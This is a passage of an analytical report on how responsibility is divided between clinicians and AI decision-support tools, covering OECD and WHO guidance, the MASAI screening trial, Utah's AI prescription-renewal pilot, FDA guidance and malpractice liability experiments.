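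**When a tool may act alone.** The OECD suggests that governments issue guidelines on when the evidence is good enough to use a tool, given the patient and the stage of care. The guidelines should clarify when human oversight is necessary and when a tool may be "autonomous with appropriate review". For example, a government might let software clear routine X-rays of healthy job applicants but require a clinician to read the X-ray of anyone with a persistent cough. The OECD does not define "appropriate review", which could mean a radiologist re-reading the X-ray the same day or an auditor checking a sample once a year. The OECD also wants governments to provide for human oversight and decision-making in situations that ethical guidelines do not clearly cover.

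A clinician's involvement can also affect how strictly regulators treat the product. The OECD gives the example of AI scribes, which write notes from a consultation. US regulators considered them low risk because a doctor was involved, while in the European Union they originally counted as high risk because developers had trained them on personal health information. If regulators relax scrutiny because a doctor will check the output, they rely on that doctor to catch errors that the developer might otherwise have had to prevent.

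The OECD says governments should define how to deal with harm from the use of an AI tool, and suggests that they might also cover tools that companies sell directly to patients. But the checklist question is only whether there is clarity on how liability is managed in care settings. A country could answer yes whether it made clinicians pay for every wrong output or compensated patients from a public fund.

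The OECD lists liability with procurement and reimbursement among the "enablers" that help AI spread, and accountability among the "guardrails". A clear liability rule may well encourage hospitals to buy AI tools, but it can still be unfair to clinicians or leave patients without compensation. The checklist has separate ethics questions based partly on the principle of justice, but the OECD does not apply that principle to the question of who should pay.

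Other parts of the checklist would help governments answer these questions. The OECD recommends model cards, which are standard summaries of a tool's intended use, performance, limitations and risks, and says developers should update them as the tool changes. It also recommends monitoring tools after approval, with a way to report and correct falling performance.

### How many countries have acted

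The OECD used surveys and desk research to compare its 38 members, which then reviewed the results. Seven members (18%) had a national oversight body for AI in health: Belgium, France, Luxembourg, New Zealand, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom. Another seven were working towards one. These bodies supervise the use of AI at the national level, so having one is weak evidence that clinicians check each output.

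These bodies also differ considerably. New Zealand's expert group requires every AI project to be registered if it uses the national health service's data or if the service will deploy it. The group assesses these projects against a checklist. Luxembourg's entry is based on a bill that names the country's medicines agency as the authority for AI in medical devices.

Only France, or 3% of members, had national legislation specific to AI in health, though the OECD gave Finland, Italy and Spain partial credit. The OECD says France's 2021 bioethics law requires clinicians to tell patients when they use AI and requires human oversight of any AI involved in decisions. WHO linked the same reform to human warranty. The OECD does not report any rule in the law on who pays when the tool and the clinician are both wrong.

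AI in health is also subject to rules that the 3% figure does not count. In 61% of member countries, the national approach to approving medical devices already covers AI, and general laws on negligence and data protection apply as well. Only Australia, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom (11%) had changed national procurement to take account of AI in health. This matters because the purchase contract is the easiest place for a hospital to demand error rates and notice of updates.

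The report's third chapter, which contains these figures, has none on liability, or on how many countries have settled accountability across a tool's life or decided when a tool may act alone. It covers six of the checklist's nine policy areas, and only some of the questions in each. The OECD's data therefore cannot show how many members have decided who would pay for a missed tumour. WHO/Europe's survey is more useful here because it asked about liability standards, but it leaves out OECD members such as Japan and the United States.

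### WHO and the OECD compared

While WHO writes mainly for health ministries, the OECD writes for governments and AI actors in every sector, and its health checklist is for policymakers. Its separate advice for companies, *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), sets out six voluntary steps by which multinational companies that supply, build or use AI can find and deal with the harm they may cause. All OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the European Union back the guidance, according to the OECD's *AI risks and incidents*. It would cover a company that sells imaging software in several countries or an international chain of private hospitals, but probably not a single public hospital.

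| | WHO | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Health ministries, with advice for developers, hospitals and clinicians | Governments and AI actors in all sectors, with separate guidance for companies |
| The clinician's place | Can override the tool and should not be solely accountable | Needs training and a say in design; no position on her share of accountability |
| Autonomous use | Full human control, with exceptions where evidence is compelling | Governments decide when a tool may act alone, with review |
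| Redress | Several forms, including compensation and sanctions, from governments and companies | Information for challenging an output; voluntary remediation by companies |
| Liability | Compares several legal rules without choosing one | Asks governments to define it |

WHO's guidance is more useful to a clinician facing blame for a wrong output, because it gives reasons why she should not take all the blame. The OECD named the user as one of three parties who might be liable but went no further. Its guidance is more useful on training. The OECD wants clinicians to know how to question an output that conflicts with their own knowledge. It found that 29% of member countries had a national approach to building the workforce's awareness or skills in AI. France has made training in AI and digital health compulsory for all health students and set aside €119 million to train 500,000 professionals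 over five years. Training can help a radiologist notice a doubtful reading, but it does not give her the software's error rate or any say in its settings.

WHO presumes that a human stays in control and wants compelling evidence before a tool is allowed to act alone. The OECD treats autonomy as one of the options open to a government, and it gives more weight than WHO does to the harm patients may suffer when a useful tool is delayed or never introduced. The two approaches could lead to the same rule for a thoroughly tested tool. Where the evidence is thin, a ministry that followed WHO would keep a clinician in control, while one that used the OECD's checklist would weigh the risk of errors against the harm from waiting.

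WHO also describes more fully what an injured patient should receive. The OECD's transparency principle calls for giving people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. This could help someone wrongly excluded from treatment by a risk score, because the hospital could still correct the decision. But a patient whose tumour went unnoticed for months needs treatment and perhaps money, and challenging the original reading provides neither. The last step in the OECD's guidance for companies is to provide remediation or co-operate in it "when appropriate", but the guidance is voluntary, and a patient could not use it to force a developer to pay.

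WHO's guidance on liability is also more developed than the OECD's. The OECD identified the liability gap in 2024 and, two years later, posed it as a question for governments. The two sets of guidance can still be used together, and the OECD names WHO's principles among those that countries may adopt. A health ministry could use the OECD's checklist to discover that it has no rule for cases where a clinician accepts a wrong output, then consult WHO's guidance on the possible rules and their drawbacks, though it would still have to choose one itself.

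## Which tasks go to the tool and which to the clinician

Neither WHO nor the OECD tells hospitals how to arrange work between a clinician and a decision support tool. Strong and colleagues group the arrangements into three broad modes: the software assists or gives a second reading, sorts cases, or drafts something for a clinician to verify. To work out who is responsible, it helps to divide these modes further by who judges first, who can override the result and what the record shows afterwards.

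### From advice to action

A tool has the least independence when it gives advice after the clinician has made her own judgment. For example, a radiologist reads the chest X-ray and enters a provisional finding before opening the software's marks, then keeps or changes her finding. If the system saves both versions, anyone who reviews the case later can tell whether she changed her finding after seeing the marks. AI Consult works partly this way, because it comments on a diagnosis or prescription the clinician has already entered. The drawback is that the clinician does all the work she would have done without the software and must also review its advice.

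Hospitals may save time by showing radiologists the software's advice before they read an image. The radiologist opens the image with suspicious regions already marked. She can reject a mark or add a finding, and she signs the report. The record contains the marks and the report, but not what she would have concluded without the software. If she misses a tumour, nobody can tell whether she would have missed it anyway or stopped looking because the software had marked nothing.

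Software can also act as a second reader. In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. If software replaces one of them, the software and the radiologist can each produce a result without access to the other's. Neither result overrides the other, and if they differ, the hospital can have another radiologist decide. This leaves a fuller record than most arrangements because it includes two separate readings and a reason for the final decision.

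When software sorts cases by risk, its score determines how soon a clinician reads an image, as in the English trial of qXR, or how many clinicians read it. A radiologist can disagree with the score only once she reaches the image, which may be at the bottom of the queue. Before then, only someone with other information can override the score, such as a family doctor who phones to say that the patient is coughing blood. The hospital needs to keep a record of the score, the threshold used that day and the time of the reading.

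The most independent tools act without review in a defined class of cases, such as renewing prescriptions for blood pressure tablets. No clinician sees the case before the action takes effect, so an override can come only afterwards or from someone later in the process, such as the pharmacist. Because no clinician will remember the case, the record has to show what information the software received, which version was running, what it did and who is responsible for it.

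### Fewer human readings in the MASAI trial

In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI software both sorted mammograms and advised radiologists. According to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious findings for them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups and left 19 out of the analysis.

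The final results, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), show 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The paper defines interval cancers as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are a better test of safety than the number of cancers found, because a programme can find more tumours and still miss the fast-growing ones.

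The researchers used a non-inferiority design to test whether AI-supported screening was worse by more than a margin they had fixed in advance, and found that it was not. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The percentage is right, but it reflects roughly 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

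Standard double reading detected 73.8% of the cancers, and according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the AI group's advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.031). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a correct negative result. With AI, radiologists also had fewer readings to do.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI. The trial therefore supports dropping the second human reading when the software's score is low, but it offers no direct evidence for dropping the human reading when there is only one, as in the case of the missed tumour. The trial also tested the sorting and the marks together, so its result does not show how much each contributed.

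### Clinician, tool and both together

Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which AI could improve clinicians' performance, but full complementarity, where the pair does better than either alone, was uncommon. The effect varied with how the clinician and AI worked together and with the clinician's expertise. This gives reason to doubt the OECD's 2024 brief, which claimed that people working with AI repeatedly outperform either people or AI alone.

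Comparing clinicians with and without a tool can help a hospital decide whether to buy it. To decide whether a clinician should check every output, the hospital also needs to know how well the tool performs alone.

Many studies that compare clinicians with and without AI don't report how the AI does alone. Strong and colleagues found 67 such comparisons in diagnosis, and 36 of them included results for the AI alone. In 42 of the 67, several readers interpreted the cases or the same clinicians worked with and without the tool. Researchers typically shuffled the cases or left a break between the two rounds to keep memory of a case from affecting the second reading.

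Across all types of task, 76 of 87 comparisons favoured clinicians who had AI. Strong and colleagues warn against treating this as an estimate of how well the tools work, because the studies measured different things, often in controlled settings, and relatively few followed patients' outcomes. The individual results suggest that the benefits depend on who is reading the images. AI helped trainee radiologists find hip fractures and gave useful second readings to non-radiologists reading emergency chest X-rays. One tool for detecting bleeding in the skull worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. Tools that often raised false alarms gave clinicians more to review.

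A hospital therefore cannot assume that a clinician and a tool together will do a particular task better than either would alone. It needs results for the tool alone, for clinicians like its own working alone, and for the two together.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a move towards letting AI act without review. Doctronic, a US health technology company, runs software that handles prescription renewal requests. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to do this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

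The patient proves her identity and names the drug. The software checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in her health. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. It covers about 190 drugs, but not controlled substances, injections or drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

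The pilot has three planned phases. In the first, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The company will then check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Accounts differ on how long full review should last. Michelle Mello of Stanford writes in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that it covers the first 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says it covers the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be far more.

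Physicians were still approving every prescription renewal the software handled in October 2026, according to a Hungarian news report, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Early coverage had described the software as renewing prescriptions without physicians.

Over the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. In about 2 of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewal but neither physician thought the software had enough information. Nobody knows whether any of those renewals would have caused harm. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who thought it had been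 too cautious in 31% of them.

Doctronic's own physicians supplied these judgements, and the sample was small. Utah has since started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

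The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) assigns most of the risk to Doctronic. The company is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service, and must protect the state agencies from the cost of any claims. Patients keep all their legal remedies. Becker's reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a physician.

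Doctronic's terms of service, however, claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that a doctor–patient relationship existed and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and preventing the company from using the other two terms against claims over renewals, on the grounds that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. A malpractice insurer generally pays only what the company owes, so if a court upheld the disclaimer, an injured patient could be left with the loss despite Doctronic's insurance.

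Utah announced three more pilots in October 2026. The state promised clearer liability provisions and outside evaluation for one of them, a renewal service from the company August AI, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

### Whether a clinician must check every output

In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board argued that at every refill a clinician must reassess the dose, the side effects, any new interactions and whether the drug still works (Utah Medical Board, 2026). Without this, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

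The case for universal review is strongest where the clinician may have information that the software lacks. A defined class is supposed to contain only simple cases, but the software has to identify those cases from the information it has. Doctronic's software relies on pharmacy dispensing data and the patient's own answers. The state's AI office acknowledged that dispensing data may not show recent blood tests, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy or another doctor's decision to stop the drug. A patient who does not know her kidneys are failing cannot report it, so her request will look routine. A physician could spot the problem from her full record, but probably not from only the information the software collected.

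Rare errors are another reason for caution. If a dangerous error has not occurred in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 250 faultless renewals, the rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 patients in every 100,000. Software can also repeat the same mistake for every similar patient, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

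Supporters of delegation can reply that it should be compared with ordinary practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its memorandum that clinicians covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue, with little review of recent results. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug from the pharmacy's own records, without the prescriber's approval. Delay is also dangerous. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the office cites an estimate that links missed medication to some 125,000 US deaths a year. Approving routine renewals also leaves physicians less time for sicker patients.

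Some checks also take as much work as the task they are meant to replace. Hydari and Muzaffar argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) that organisations can more easily hand over a task when its output takes little effort to verify and someone else can take responsibility for it. A radiologist can verify a mark on an X-ray by looking at one spot, but to verify that a film is clear she has to read all of it, as she would have done without the software. If the hospital expects to save time on clear films but also insists that she check every one, she will have to hurry. The hospital might learn more from having a sample carefully re-read.

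The Utah officials conceded that their comparison with ordinary practice was imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her, and missing information matters most in long-term illness. The officials largely accepted the board's argument about flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and certain blood thinners. They proposed taking flecainide off the list and requiring a physician visit at about day 90 for patients on those blood thinners.

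They did not suspend the pilot, however. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied to the board that the programme was operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision. That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but not to begin the second, when most of those reviews will stop.

Whether a clinician should review a tool's output depends on what the clinician knows that the tool does not, how soon an error would come to light and whether anyone could still correct it. These differ between tasks, so it is hard to justify either reviewing every output or always letting the tool act alone. A 30-day renewal of a cholesterol drug for a stable patient is a reasonable candidate for delegation. A clinician should still review an apparently clear X-ray from a patient with a lasting cough, because the clinician can take the cough into account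 and a missed tumour may stay hidden for months. The value of review also depends on whether clinicians notice wrong outputs, which experiments on automation bias have tested.

Regulators also need a rule for when physicians can stop reviewing every prescription. Nolla Health, another company in Utah, has an app that prescribes creams and gels for acne. At first, two physicians review every prescription. In the second stage, physicians review every prescription after it is issued, and in the third they review a sample of at least 10%. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the company can move to the next stage only if the physicians agree with at least 95% of the prescriptions and the software misses no patient whom it should have excluded or referred.

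This is clearer than a fixed number of cases, but the test may be small. The initial phase would involve 100 patients, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Perhaps only a handful will have a condition that rules out treatment, so a perfect score would show little about whether the tool catches rarer ones. That may be an acceptable risk for creams and gels.

### Independent review under the FDA's guidance

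In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of the FDA's definition of a device. The FDA explains how it interprets this exclusion in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

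- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also point out anything missing or unusual in the patient's data. An explanation such as "high risk because of age and blood pressure" would probably not be enough, because it leaves out how the developers tested the software.

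The clinician also needs time to review a recommendation. The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is urgent, partly because automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood pressure might not be regulated as a device, but a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours would be. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved urgency from the criterion on recommendations to the criterion on independent review, but still did not define "time-critical".

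The criterion requires the developer to intend that clinicians can review the software's recommendations, but it does not require clinicians to carry out that review. A tool that clearly explains its data and limitations could therefore meet the criterion and avoid device regulation, even if busy clinicians accepted every recommendation without reviewing it. A clinician could still fairly complain about a developer that withheld the information she needed for the review.

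The chest X-ray tool does not qualify for this exclusion because it analyses images, so it remains a device however well its marks are explained. Doctronic's software would also have difficulty qualifying once physicians stopped reviewing each case, because no professional would examine the basis of its recommendations. The guidance also treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. The FDA's apparent decision not to intervene in Utah is therefore better understood as restraint in enforcement than as a finding that the software qualified for the exclusion.

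### A role specification for the chest X-ray tool

The hospital in the missed-tumour case could have written down everyone's role before it switched the software on. For example, if a hospital uses the software to order the queue and to advise clinicians after they have read a film themselves, its specification could require a clinician's report before any film leaves the department.

| Task | Conditions of use | Who decides | Who may override | Who monitors | Who reports errors |
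|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the reading queue | Frontal films of adults only | Software, using a threshold that the medical director approved | Radiologist or family doctor, by moving a film up | Radiology manager, using waiting times | Radiologist, to the manager |
| Mark suspicious regions | Marks appear after the clinician saves a first finding | Reporting clinician | Reporting clinician, who can reject any mark | Lead radiologist, using monthly figures on changed findings | Reporting clinician to the hospital; hospital to the developer |
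| Report a film as normal | Clinician knows the symptoms and reads the whole film | Reporting clinician | Second radiologist, if the family doctor asks for another reading | Lead radiologist, by having colleagues re-read a random sample | Whoever finds the miss, to the hospital; hospital to the patient and the developer |
| Act on a cough that continues after a normal report | Every such patient, whatever the software found | Family doctor, with the patient | Patient, by asking for another opinion | Family practice, using a recall list | Family doctor, to the hospital |
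| Change the threshold or install an update | Developer supplies test results; hospital tries the change on its own past films | Medical director | Lead radiologist, by restoring the old version | Hospital on its own films; developer across all customers | Developer, to every hospital within 24 hours of finding a serious fault |
| Suspend the software | Misses exceed an agreed limit, or a serious error has no explanation | Lead radiologist | Medical director, who alone can restart it | Medical director | Hospital, to the developer and the regulator |

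The software decides only the order of the queue, and the medical director is responsible for the threshold. The table includes the family doctor because a normal report can end the search for a cause too early. The 24-hour limit comes from the Utah acne pilot, in which Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

Following the specification takes somewhat longer, because the clinician reads each film before seeing the tool's marks. A hospital with too few radiologists might show the marks from the start, but it would then have no record of each clinician's first judgement and should probably re-read more films. The hospital also cannot make the reporting clinician solely responsible for meeting the conditions in the table. She can promise to read the whole of every film, but the hospital decides how many films she has to read in a session.

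## The case for holding the clinician responsible

Many regulators, insurers and doctors think clinicians should answer for wrong AI outputs they act on. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) sets out the argument for this view before rejecting it. According to this argument, clinicians have always gathered information from colleagues and machines, weighed it and made the final decision. Spotting errors in that information is part of their job, so they are responsible for the result if they miss an error or act on bad advice.

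The argument has some force in the case of the missed tumour. The software had only an image and a code. The reporting clinician had the same image and, if the family doctor had filled in the request properly, also knew about the cough. She could reject the software's result without permission. Once she signed the report, nobody was likely to look at the film again until the patient got worse.

The clinician also belongs to a regulated profession. Her regulator can investigate her, make her retrain or remove her from the register, which protects future patients. Smith and colleagues accept that software companies face no comparable professional regulation. A device regulator may be able to withdraw a product, but its developers don't need a licence to build another.

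Patients also benefit from having one person to turn to. A patient who learns that her tumour was visible on a scan months ago wants to know how it was missed, and she can ask the clinician named on the report. Without that name, she might have to go from the hospital to the developer to the supplier of the image archive, each blaming another. This is a reason for the clinician to explain what happened, but it doesn't follow that the clinician should also pay the damages.

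### Who holds this view

The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) tells doctors that "you remain responsible for all your clinical decisions and actions". It says doctors should know a tool's purpose and main limits, and check its output "as far as is reasonably practicable". If they reject its advice and the decision matters for the patient's care, they should record why. The council also says that a doctor's registration cannot be transferred to an AI system. According to MIMS's *AI in healthcare*, the Malaysian Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for their decisions. MIMS itself advises clinicians to maintain the skills they would need to overrule a tool.

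In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, the UK's General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take with AI. It also expects developers, employers or doctors who created, tested or updated a tool to remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use.

The US Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, went further in 2024. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* says the physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur", as quoted by the legal news site JD Supra. But the federation also said that how far a board should hold a doctor accountable depends on the context. TechTarget reports that the federation acknowledged that state boards cannot regulate AI directly, although they can discipline the clinicians who use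 it. This is one reason for the federation's focus on doctors, but it is not evidence that the doctor was most at fault.

Insurers and similar bodies tell doctors much the same thing. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, says doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make with AI tools. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a South African article written from a malpractice insurance perspective, calls the practitioner "solely responsible for the patient's outcome".

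The regulators in New Zealand and the United Kingdom hold doctors responsible for their own decisions, which leaves room for a developer to be responsible for its testing. Under the federation's sentence and the South African article, the doctor answers for the harm or the outcome, whatever caused it. This broader claim is much harder to defend, because a patient can do badly even when the doctor has decided carefully.

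Clinicians often accept responsibility. *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (Khumalo and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with 18 health professionals in cancer care and one developer of medical AI. Several clinicians firmly believed that they were accountable to the patient, because the tool only supports them and they check its results. "So, it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI," one said. A few thought the matter unclear, and one said that developers were responsible for using enough data and keeping false alarms low.

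For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and developers at one English hospital trust. Twenty-eight thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share accountability, so at least 11 held both views. One doctor mentioned signing the treatment orders, then asked, "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for a bad outcome, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

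Researchers also lean towards holding the clinician responsible. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 13 of the 27 papers on accountability did so. Some of the 13 reasoned that the tools are not yet reliable or explainable enough to be used without a responsible human, a justification that would weaken if the tools improved. Two of the papers noted that others have a growing influence over decisions for which the clinician still answers, which Strong and colleagues call a "responsibility-control mismatch". Few studies tested any arrangement, so the count is better evidence of what researchers assume than of what protects patients.

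### How negligence law leads to the clinician

A patient who sues for negligence in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, that the clinician breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. A radiologist clearly owes a duty to the patient whose film she is reading. In the case of the missed tumour, the argument would mostly be about breach, meaning whether a reasonably careful radiologist with this film and this history would have reported the shadow. Careful radiologists miss some visible tumours, so the miss alone does not prove negligence. The patient would also have to show that the months of delay made her worse off.

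Under this test, the court does not have to decide who built the software. The patient has a signed report, and another radiologist can judge from the film whether the tumour was easy to see. A claim against the developer would require evidence about training data and testing that might be available only to the developer. Lawyers are also used to claims against radiologists. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a UK review in which most radiology claims concerned an allegedly missed or delayed diagnosis of a tumour.

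Whether a clinician breached their duty depends on the standard of care, and countries differ in who applies it. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares the United States, where a lay jury usually chooses between experts hired by the two sides, with Germany, where the court appoints an independent medical expert whose opinion is often decisive. Courts in both countries used to rely heavily on what doctors customarily did, but they now tend to ask what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available.

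Under this more flexible standard, a tool's output is one of the things a competent doctor might take into account, and following it is not a complete defence. If a tool recommends an unusual dose and the patient is harmed, the doctor has to show that a careful colleague might have given that dose. Rejecting the output is not automatically negligent, but the doctor will need a reason, particularly if the hospital uses the tool routinely and the tool turns out to have been right.

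The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that liability could discourage doctors from using AI well. Courts tend to favour standard care, but much of the promise of medical AI lies in recommending different care for particular patients.

In the United States, the learned intermediary doctrine can shift liability further towards the clinician. The maker of a prescription drug or medical device must warn of its dangers, but the doctrine lets it warn the doctor instead of every patient. The reasoning is that the doctor understands both the product and the patient, and so can judge whether the risk is worth taking and what to tell the patient about it.

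Suppose the developer of the chest X-ray software had warned radiologists that it often missed tumours behind the heart, and a radiologist relied on a "clear" result without looking there. The patient would probably lose a claim that the developer should have warned her directly. Her case against the radiologist would be stronger, because the radiologist knew of the weakness. But if the developer knew about these misses and wrote only that the software "may not detect all abnormalities", a court could find the warning inadequate, and then the doctrine would not protect the developer. The doctrine also would not normally defeat a claim that the software itself was defective, if the court accepted that software is a product.

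The learned intermediary doctrine fits drugs better than imaging software. A doctor chooses a drug for one patient after considering the alternatives, whereas a hospital usually buys imaging software for every patient who has an X-ray. The developer's warning may go to the purchasing department and never reach the radiologist. She then lacks the knowledge the doctrine assumes she has, and it is hard to see why a warning given to someone else should count against her.

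US device law also rests partly on the assumption that the clinician is in charge. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, says that when Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, it saw no need to regulate some decision support software because the decision was still firmly the physician's. This assumption can therefore reduce both the developer's liability and the scrutiny its product receives before sale.

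Few courts have ruled on how this applies to AI. Tacconelli and colleagues ran an experiment partly because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Most malpractice claims settle out of court and out of the public record, or take years to litigate, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* described courts as seemingly reluctant to hold developers liable, but so few decisions are a weak basis for predicting future rulings.

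### Experiments with mock jurors

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One had no AI, and the others varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates.

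In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed. Her mistake was the same in both versions. Bernstein calls the difference an "AI penalty".

The result for a bleed that both the radiologist and the AI missed is more relevant to the missed tumour. Half the participants sided with the patient, compared with 56% when there was no AI. The difference is small and may be due to chance, so the software's agreement gave the radiologist little protection, if any. When participants also learned the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "clear" results that are wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think AI gets everything right and judge radiologists less harshly once they know it does not. A radiologist could use the error rate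 in her defence only if the developer had measured it and she or her lawyer could obtain it.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment by the same group, which tested whether the order of work affects how people judge the radiologist. The 282 participants read about an emergency patient with a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient was given a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two readings.

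The error and the injury were the same in both versions, yet the radiologist's apparent fault depended on a procedure that a hospital would often decide. This gives radiologists a legal as well as a clinical reason to want to save a first finding before they see the software's marks. But the legal benefit may not extend to the missed tumour. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a double reading reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

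Other experiments have looked at treatment decisions. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for either standard or non-standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 members of the US public, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German physicians. In the story, a woman with ovarian cancer comes to harm after chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

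When the AI recommended the standard dose, the US public gave doctors who accepted the advice an average rating of 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. German physicians gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the US averages were close, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from following non-standard AI advice, as Price and colleagues feared it would.

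That conclusion is better supported for the US public than for the German physicians, who were included to represent the experts German courts appoint. The physicians' ratings don't rule out a preference of up to 0.67 points for accepting non-standard advice, which is almost as large as the gap for standard advice. The physicians also came from four academic hospitals and may not have had the experience of court experts. In every group and every version, the average rating was above the middle of the scale, although the patient had been harmed. Most of these differences are therefore between decisions that people on average considered reasonable.

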